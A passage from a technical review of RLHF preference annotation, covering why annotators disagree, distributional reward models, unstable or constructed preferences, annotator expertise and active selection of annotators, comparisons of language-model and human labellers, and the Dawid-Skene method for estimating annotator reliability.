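| Errors | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories concern refusals, including whether to refuse and how to word the refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from annotator error.

The coding supports this only in part. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a difference doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. To test that, the researchers would have needed to code pairs on which annotators agreed and see whether large differences in length were rarer there. They also left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where random errors are probably most common. The coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

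Yeh and colleagues examined a sample of HH pairs and found six sources of unreliability. They give the shares for pairs with low annotator agreement and for pairs where annotators agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source | Example | Low agreement | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The board-game pair | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, little context | Legoland or shopping for a visitor to San Diego | 28% | 0% |
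| Different criteria | Asking follow-up questions or recommending e-book software at once | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about making friends, one of which some people find good enough | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | Two replies that help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Two replies that miss the point of a joke | 4% | 36% |

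The 2% for mislabelling covers only the low-agreement pairs, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset. HH comes with one choice per pair, so the low agreement is presumably among the annotators Yeh and colleagues recruited. If the original annotator made an obvious mistake, the new annotators would agree with each other and contradict the old label, so the pair would not be in the low-agreement group. Yeh and colleagues themselves call human error a significant source of unreliability.

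The last two sources are close to absent preferences. HH had no "both are bad" option, so annotators had to choose between two burglary plans even if they preferred neither. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding that option, along with "both are good".

Both studies infer causes from reading the pairs, which can't show whether an annotator would choose the same way again. *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, provides better evidence that some differences are stable. Models that accounted for the individual annotator predicted the ratings more accurately than models that predicted a consensus. Random slips would not produce this gain, because knowing who gave a rating does not help to predict them. But some of the gain may reflect how strictly each annotator uses the scale rather than different values. The annotators all lived in the United States and rated prompts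 without responses, so the result may not apply to judgements of helpfulness.

### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's scores distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. They trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's merged scores and measured the gap it predicted between the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points on pairs with agreement, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The predicted gap was therefore almost as large when annotators were deeply divided as when they agreed.

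Training on each annotator's label separately did not solve this. The researchers used the size of the predicted gap to predict which pairs annotators disagreed on. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with disagreement is rated as more likely to be disputed than a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on separate labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49, about the same as models trained on merged labels.

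Zhang and colleagues propose instead giving each response a distribution of rewards, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two responses' rewards, $r_A - r_B$, also has a distribution. The area under it between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of annotators who call a tie, the area from 0.5 to 1.5 is the share who slightly prefer A, and the area above 1.5 is the share who strongly prefer A. Training brings these predicted shares close to the real ones. If two responses have equal means and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will strongly prefer A and 23% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

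This approach raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy in predicting which response annotators chose. A version that predicts the whole spread of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even with an AUROC of 0.65, a model puts a divided pair and a clear pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge model declared a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with agreement. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse. WildBench's judge always favoured complying, so a developer who had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would lose points.

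### Answers with no preference behind them

Distributional reward models assume that each label expresses a preference, even if preferences differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. RLHF treats a label as a measurement of a preference. For this to work, the annotator must have a preference and the task must capture it.
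2. People often answer questions without having a preference, or form one while answering. They also understand the same question differently.
3. These problems are most likely with abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, and alignment increasingly depends on judgements about such questions.
4. A single answer doesn't reveal whether there is a preference behind it, and no later step of training can recover a preference that never existed.

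They conclude that developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them.

The second premise has the most evidence. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions at different times, their answers on several political issues correlated only weakly. He inferred that many had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important, as in the preference reversals between bets. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but a different setting might produce a different answer.

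The third premise is weaker because it rests on an analogy between surveys and annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question. How far the problem extends therefore has to be measured.

One objection is that preference models already allow for unstable choices. In random utility models, which include Bradley-Terry, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that such models cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from variation caused by wording or order, which the trained model should not learn.

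Suppose A wins 60 of 100 choices. This could happen because 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or because nobody has a preference and 60 people clicked the response on the left, which happened to be A. Bradley-Terry gives A the same lead of about 0.41 in log-odds in both cases. Varying the order of the responses would cancel out the effect of position, and if people without preferences chose at random, the model would correctly learn that neither response was better. Wording is a bigger problem, because most prompts appear in a dataset in only one version, so any effect of the wording stays in the labels.

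A stronger version of the objection is that richer models could include terms for each annotator and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that the causes need different treatment. Developers should exclude or downweight non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, fix confusing tasks, and train on genuine preferences even when they conflict. Consistency checks can help distinguish some of these cases, but they miss annotators who always apply their own meaning of "helpful". Detecting those annotators requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

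### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets. One was PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues deliberately collected conversations about values and controversies. The main table in Ghafouri's paper lists 136 of 683 pairs of similar PRISM prompts (20%) as inconsistent, with scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%), and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at the smaller set.

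Both figures overstate the instability, because similar prompts can have different responses. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same prompt, and someone could reasonably have given the Zuma answer a 10 and the Ramaphosa answer a 90. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses.

The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response from the same model twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The paper doesn't report how many repeated items received similar scores, so these cases show that large swings occur but not how often. The task may also explain some of the swings, since a participant could score a greeting higher next to a poor alternative than next to a good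 one.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of constructed preference, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artefacts, a model only repeated the user's prompt and received scores of 47 and 1, presumably because the participant hadn't read the response properly the first time.

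Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They take the link between content and category as evidence for their taxonomy, but it follows largely from their method, because they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

In PluriHarms, no annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they judged equivalent. On those three pairs, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

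This is reasonable evidence that wording affects judgements of harm, though it depends on a few prompts and on one researcher's view of which were equivalent. In one pair treated as equivalent, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could sensibly find the second more dangerous.

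### Whom the filter removed

The paper's best-known result concerns what happens when developers leave out inconsistent annotators. With no repeated items to use, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. Three language models assigned prompts to themes, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

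$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many randomly chosen ratings by } a}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio.

Annotators with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful than those with high ratios did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. This is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

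Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated votes by five annotators, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that filtering out the high-ratio annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they report that 17 labels changed when only low-ratio annotators voted and 11 when only high-ratio annotators did. The appendix doesn't state how many prompts the simulation covered, so it is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They attribute the change to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but a split at the median removes half of all the annotators.

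The ratio does not show whether those annotators were unreliable. Suppose five prompts in a theme run from mild to severe. A strict annotator rates them 70, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and a permissive one rates them 5, 10, 30, 70 and 90. They agree on the order, and both might give the same ratings a month later. But the variance is 124 for the strict annotator and 1,124 for the permissive one. If random sets of five ratings have a variance of about 1,100 for both, their ratios are 0.11 and 1.02. The filter would remove the permissive annotator because their ratings differ more between mild and severe requests.

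This could explain much of the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive, a pattern they say ordinary noise models handle badly. It is at least as plausible that permissive people hold a different view of harm, which the measure wrongly counts as inconsistency. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. That is evidence against a simple difference between groups, but people's thresholds for harm can vary within every group.

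Having annotators rate some items twice would show whether those with high ratios are less reliable or hold a minority view that the filter removed. Less reliable annotators would contradict themselves more often, while those with a minority view would repeat their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measure improves a reward model.

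### When developers may discard a minority label

Even an annotator with a stable preference may be the wrong person to consult. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that how to treat dissent depends on what developers want labels for. Labels can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or carry the authority of the people consulted.

| Purpose of the labels | Who should annotate | What to do with a minority label |
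|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Discard it if the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Outvote it, unless the dissenter is better informed |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views | Keep it as part of the distribution |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Count it, even if it then loses the vote |

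Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an annotator is in the minority, because the designers may overrule even a unanimous group. The relevant expertise is knowing what the designers want.

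Subject knowledge matters most when labels are evidence of a fact. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, so outvoting one dissenter is reasonable. But if a question about medication doses is so hard that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Adding more annotators of the same kind would make the majority less accurate, and one pharmacist's label could be better evidence than the other four.

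In Coyne's view, offensiveness is different because it depends on what a community thinks. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, the label should record that share, but a majority vote would record only "not offensive". High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't indicate quality, and removing people who often dissent would bias the estimate of how many people are offended.

On the authority view, annotators resemble a small legislature. Their decisions bind the designers because the group represents the public and the designers have agreed to accept the outcome. A minority can fairly lose a majority vote, but removing its labels beforehand would undermine the group's claim to represent the public. Experts' votes count the same as everyone else's. Coyne suggests this model for political controversies, including whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline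 to answer. Who won is a factual question, but whether the chatbot should answer it is a separate one.

These purposes also affect how much non-attitudes matter. A careless label is useless as evidence of a medical fact. In a survey of community views, however, indifference is itself a result, and developers should let people record it. A representative's vote counts even if they hold their opinion weakly.

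Annotators often can't tell which purpose they are serving. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain low agreement, because some people follow company policy while others follow their own views or what they think most people believe. He recommends separate annotation processes in which designers decide on style, knowledgeable people check facts and representative groups judge contested questions. Developers would still have to combine the results into one reward, and Coyne leaves open who should decide how to weight them.

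## Annotator expertise and the choice of whom to ask

A pharmacist may judge an answer about medication doses better than four laypeople combined, but has no such advantage on a question about South African politics. Expertise is therefore a kind of reliability that depends on both the annotator and the item. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines it as the ability to assess an item reliably according to one's own underlying preferences. By this definition, an expert must know something about the subject but can have unusual tastes.

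If developers knew which annotators were reliable on which pairs, they could send each pair to someone reliable on it. This often helps a lot in simulations, but simulated annotators make only the kinds of mistakes that researchers program into them. Tests on human data show smaller and less consistent gains.

### Reliability as a number

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter $\beta$ added (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in DPO). Researchers often call it the Boltzmann model:

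$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

If the first response is better by 1 point, an annotator with a $\beta$ of 0 picks it 50% of the time. This rises to 52% at a $\beta$ of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. A larger gap has the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so an annotator with a $\beta$ of 1 also reaches 95% when the gap is 3 points. To represent expertise, Daniels-Koch and Freedman let $\beta$ vary with the pair as well as the annotator, so the pharmacist might have a $\beta$ of 3 on doses and 0.5 on politics.

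The formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so researchers cannot estimate either one from choices alone. An annotator who is right 73% of the time may have a $\beta$ of 1 on a gap of 1 point, or a $\beta$ of 0.5 on a gap of 2 points. Doubling every reward and halving every $\beta$ changes none of the probabilities. Researchers therefore need a reference, such as a pair with a known gap or an annotator whose $\beta$ they set to 1 by convention.

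The ratio of two annotators' $\beta$ values is easier to find. If two people judge the same pair many times and are right 73% and 95% of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second person's $\beta$ is about three times the first's, whatever the gap. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, tested this method on two simulated annotators with $\beta$ values of 0.01 (almost guessing) and 1. They rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.061, which they consider accurate. But rescaling removes the error from the larger estimate, so nearly all the remaining error must come from the estimate for the weaker annotator. That estimate was therefore typically off by about 0.25 or more.

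### Four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much a learning algorithm gains from asking the right annotator. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Because the benchmark has a true reward, the researchers could generate answers from four artificial annotators. Each annotator had a different speciality, where $\beta$ peaked at 1, and became less reliable on clips further from it.

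The table gives the average final return over five runs, with the standard deviation. Returns in this benchmark range from 0 to 1,000.

| Annotator and choice of pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random annotator, uncertain pairs | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert annotator, uncertain pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert annotator, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
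| Most expert annotator, uncertain and similar pairs | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

"Uncertain" pairs are those for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions. The researchers also tried pairs of similar clips, because two very different clips may belong to different specialities, and then no annotator can compare them well.

Asking the most expert annotator more than tripled the return for walking, a difference of almost seven standard errors. For pole balancing, the return nearly doubled, but the runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. The differences between the ways of choosing pairs are also mostly within the variation between runs.

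Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the selection rule the true $\beta$ values, and no humans took part. They acknowledge that always picking the most expert person is not feasible with real people, because nobody can observe their expertise directly. The results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help. They do not show how much of the gain depends on choosing annotators, because the experiment did not test an algorithm that has the same knowledge but accepts answers from random annotators and gives less weight to the unreliable ones.

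Another approach is to tolerate a mixed group instead of choosing among its members. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) drew answers at random from 100 scripted annotators. Some were short-sighted, some readily called ties, and each reversed up to 20% of their answers. The researchers kept the reward model's predictions within a narrow range and combined several reward models, giving more weight to confident ones. They report that this helped PEBBLE recover the performance it had lost to inconsistent feedback. But their annotators had general flaws and no specialities, and tolerating a mixed group is probably harder when most annotators know nothing about most items, as in the experiment with four specialists.

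### When mistakes are informative

Asking the most reliable annotator is not always best. Comparisons show how much better one response is than another only through annotators' mistakes, so an annotator who sometimes confuses close responses can be more informative than one who never errs (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*).

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. For a comparison between two responses with a true gap of $\Delta$, the information about the size of the gap is

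$$I = \beta^2\, p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

and after $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

| True gap | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.235 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.197 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

At a gap of 3, the annotator with a $\beta$ of 3 makes a mistake about once in 8,000 comparisons. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take around 3,600 of their answers, but only about 90 from the annotator with a $\beta$ of 1. At the smaller gaps, the more reliable annotator is more informative. The annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.1 is nearly useless at every gap, because almost all of their mistakes are random.

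For any gap, information is highest when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, where an annotator is right about 92% of the time. Human annotators are probably less accurate than that on a typical pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again in 68% of cases after three days. If their errors were independent, they were right about 80% of the time by their own standards, which puts $\beta\Delta$ at about 1.4. This is a rough figure from ten people, but it suggests that a more reliable annotator would also be more informative on most preference pairs, with exceptions mainly among easy ones.

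Barnett and colleagues' own test used easy pairs. Simulated annotators compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly, and the algorithm had to learn how much each feature counted, on a scale from −10 to 10. There were 21 annotators, with known $\beta$ values from 0 to 4. Before each comparison, the algorithm predicted how accurate its estimates would be after asking each annotator, then asked the most useful one. Over 100 comparisons, this beat always asking the most reliable annotator, choosing at random, and always using a $\beta$ of 1. The algorithm first asked reliable annotators to learn which features were good or bad, then less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

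On these scales, the gaps are often very large. If cleanliness has a weight of 5 and two restaurants differ by 3 points on it, they are 15 points apart on that feature alone. An annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would be right 95% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 4 would almost never be wrong. The advantage of less reliable annotators would be smaller if the choice were between two similar answers from the same language model.

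The result also depends on annotators making mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes. Suppose someone clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, however large the gap. An algorithm that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 would infer a gap of 3 points, even if the true gap were 10. It would also infer a gap of 3 if the annotator's true $\beta$ were 2 and the true gap 1.5. And if the dissenting 5% have different tastes, their choices don't show how large the gap is for everyone else. Barnett and colleagues list among their simplifications that $\beta$ values are known and constant, that annotators have no systematic bias, and that they all share the same reward.

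### Choosing annotators on a budget

Freedman and colleagues extend the problem to annotators who charge different prices. At each step, their algorithm either acts on the information it has or pays to ask a particular annotator a question. It simulates several future steps to estimate whether an answer would be worth its price, whereas Barnett and colleagues' method looks one question ahead. The algorithm still needs the $\beta$ values as input, so if they are unknown, a separate procedure estimates them first.

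The size of a gap can matter even to someone who only wants the best option. For example, a system might recommend conferences to a student who values application papers at 8 points, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead, the order of the three types would be the same, but the second conference would win by 5.2 to 5.0. Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only needs the right order still holds for the final choice of conference, but getting that order right may require knowing the size of the gaps between paper types.

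The algorithm could ask three simulated professors with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the task, it earned more than algorithms that gather all their feedback at the start. This comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers had those algorithms consult only the professor with a $\beta$ of 0.01, who was barely better than a coin toss. The algorithm also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

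That professor's mistakes can't have helped much either. He would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if application papers were worth 8 points, and 50.25% of the time if they were worth 6. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps. The gain more likely came from asking the reliable professor at useful moments.

In a second application, the "annotators" are three Covid tests used in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a PCR test ($62). Freedman and colleagues' method identified the best vaccine with few tests. An algorithm that vaccinated at every step and never tested earned slightly more, but it never identified the best vaccine.

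The trial also shows how easy it is to get the scale of $\beta$ wrong. The published values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% at a gap of 1 point, which are plausible for the three tests. But the healthiest and sickest patients in the simulation are 7.5 points apart, and at that gap the survey is right 94% of the time and the other two almost always. The researchers' own theorem requires dividing by the gap, which they appear not to have done. This would make the cheap test much better than intended.

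### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose which pair to label as well as who should label it. Their reward model gives each response a weighted sum of features, so there are many unknown weights instead of one gap. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features and $\theta$ the current weights. The information from all the chosen comparisons is then a matrix:

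$$M = \sum_t \beta_t^2\, p_t(1-p_t)\, z_t z_t^{\top}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\beta_t\, \theta^{\top} z_t)$$

At each step, the algorithm picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of $M$. A larger determinant means the true weights probably lie in a smaller region. The algorithm then gets the label, updates the weights and repeats. Each annotator has a separate $\beta$ for each topic.

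In a simulation with 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 labels, choosing annotators and pairs at random left an average error of 3.30 in the weights. When the algorithm chose only the annotators, the error fell to 2.16. It fell more, to 1.48, when the algorithm chose only the pairs, and to 1.25 when it chose both.

Liu and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. They turned the recorded scores into 42,306 pairs, sorted participants into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimated a $\beta$ for every combination of group and topic. To fix the scale, they set every group's $\beta$ to 1 on the same topic. Fixing one value would have been enough, since all groups share the same reward weights. Fixing all 14 assumes that every group judges that topic equally well.

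After training on 5,000 selected labels, each reward model chose among the two to four responses to a question. The table shows the average score that participants had given the chosen responses on PRISM's 100-point scale.

| What the algorithm selected | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
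| Neither (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Selecting both gained 1.0 and 0.5 points over random selection, while selecting only annotators gained 0.6 points with the smaller batches and lost 0.2 with the larger ones. The gains were larger on some outside tests. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, selecting both raised accuracy from 79.0% to 90.6% with batches of 50, and selecting only annotators raised it to 83.1%. On programming tasks, the accuracy of every method stayed fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

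Even this test cannot show how another group of annotators would have judged the same responses, because each PRISM conversation has scores only from the participant who held it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the annotator with the highest $\beta$ is not necessarily the most informative, and conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers about legal answers. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because it assumes that less expert annotators make the same kind of mistakes as lawyers, only more often. Laypeople may consistently prefer a confident answer that misstates the law, which would train the reward model to prefer wrong answers however many laypeople developers asked. There may be good reasons to include laypeople, such as finding out whether they understand an answer, but that is a separate question from which answer is legally correct.

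### How early projects measured their annotators

The first RLHF projects on language compared annotators with the researchers who had hired them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman note that in an early OpenAI project, Ziegler and co-authors found that crowd workers often disagreed with the researchers. They also say that the later summarisation project by Stiennon and co-authors trained annotators on particular kinds of text, producing specialists in Reddit posts or CNN articles.

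Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time across that project, InstructGPT and Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant. In the first two projects, annotators disagreed with each other on 27% to 28% of pairs. Annotators therefore disagreed with researchers roughly as often as they disagreed with each other, although the comparison mixes different tasks. Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers made sense for InstructGPT, whose team wanted people who shared its judgement, but it would be a poor way to find someone who knows about medication.

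Some newer projects screen judgements as well as people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. It then tested models only on pairs where annotators had called one response much better, since people were less consistent on the others. This produces cleaner labels, but the test leaves out the close cases where expertise might matter most.

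### Experts, crowd workers and models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, reports prompts on which people without domain expertise cannot easily tell which response is better. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for images and text, the researchers recruited experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour. Even then, they found high agreement hard to achieve, possibly because an expert can know the right answer and still be unsure what the task requires, and they refined the instructions through several pilots.

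*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared three PhD students trained as coders, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models, all given the same instructions, on 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The task was to classify political texts, such as speeches and news reports, rather than to choose between responses. Models agreed with the PhD students substantially more than crowd workers did. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

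The texts that divided the students also divided the crowd workers and the models, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both the students and the more capable models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. If so, not every departure from an expert's label should be treated as a mistake.

The study is weaker evidence about expertise. The three PhD students were the study's authors, and they acknowledge that they are not experts on all 14 subjects. They differed from the crowd in training and motivation as well as knowledge, so the crowd's lower agreement may reflect less careful reading. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions and served as one of the annotators, which may have given models an advantage.

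*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) comes closer to preference data. Three domain experts from each of four online communities compared a model's response with a real one from the community, on 200 examples in total. The researchers used the experts' majority vote as the reference and concluded that pooled judgements from several models were no less reliable than those of one more human annotator. A two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one, so the result does not show that the models matched a unanimous panel.

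High agreement between models can also be misleading. Models agreed with each other more than people did in *TaP*, and *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found the same pattern when models judged whether a summary's claims came from the source article. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. But they matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time, and their judgements correlated with those labels at 0.47 and 0.50. A smaller model trained for this task reached a correlation of 0.59.

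Gehrmann suggests that the two large models respond to similar features in the text. They agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so the models' much higher agreement with each other is not evidence that they are more accurate. The smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset and could learn the raters' habits.

Models therefore appear better than crowd workers at applying written instructions to ordinary texts, at least when careful human coders set the standard. It is less clear that they are better on questions that careful non-specialists would also get wrong.

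### The cost of an expert

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects in law, education and machine learning for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. All ten had struggled to decide whether to use experts, crowd workers, models or a combination. Seven said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly, although experts were widely seen as the gold standard. Two reported difficulty keeping crowd workers from using language models, so a developer who pays for human judgements may receive a model's instead. The sample is small and consists of researchers in North America, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

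The Boltzmann formula gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary votes it takes to match one expert. On a pair with a gap of 1 point, an expert with a $\beta$ of 3 is right 95% of the time. A majority vote of eleven annotators with a $\beta$ of 1 is equally accurate, so for that pair the expert is better value if one expert label costs less than eleven ordinary ones. If the other annotators have a $\beta$ of only 0.1, matching the expert takes more than a thousand votes. These figures assume independent errors, and extra votes don't help when non-experts share a misconception.

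Since experts are expensive, developers have to decide which items to show them. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between several models to find borderline texts, which people then review before the full set is labelled. This method doesn't require estimating anyone's $\beta$, and in their data, the models tended to disagree on the texts that divided careful readers. But the method misses items on which all the models make the same mistake, and those may be the ones that most need an expert. Showing experts a random sample of the items on which the models agree would reveal how common such mistakes are.

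## Estimating an annotator's reliability from the labels

The experiments on choosing annotators mostly took each person's reliability as known. In practice, developers rarely know it, but they can often estimate it without knowing the correct answers if several people label the same items. Accurate annotators agree with each other more often than chance, while someone who guesses agrees with everyone at the chance rate.

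Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two responses with a fixed accuracy $p_j$, and their errors are independent. Annotators $j$ and $k$ then agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + a_j a_k}{2}, \qquad a_j = 2p_j - 1$$

If the first of three annotators agrees with each of the other two on 58% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%, the products $a_j a_k$ are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $a_1^2 = 0.64$, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and the first annotator's accuracy is 0.9. The other two have an accuracy of 0.6. But $a_1 = -0.8$ fits equally well and would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the annotators are, on the whole, better than chance.

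### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general version of this problem for medical records. According to R Documentation's *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery*, their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. One of the five rated every patient three times, several weeks apart.

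With more than two possible labels, a single accuracy is not enough, because annotators can be wrong in different ways. The method therefore gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the chance that the annotator answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. It then alternates between two unknowns, the true labels and the matrices:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional true label.
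2. Count how often each annotator gives each answer for each provisional label. This fills in the confusion matrices, and the share of items with each label gives the prevalences $\pi_k$.
3. Use the matrices and prevalences to recalculate the probability $T_{ik}$ that item $i$ has true label $k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

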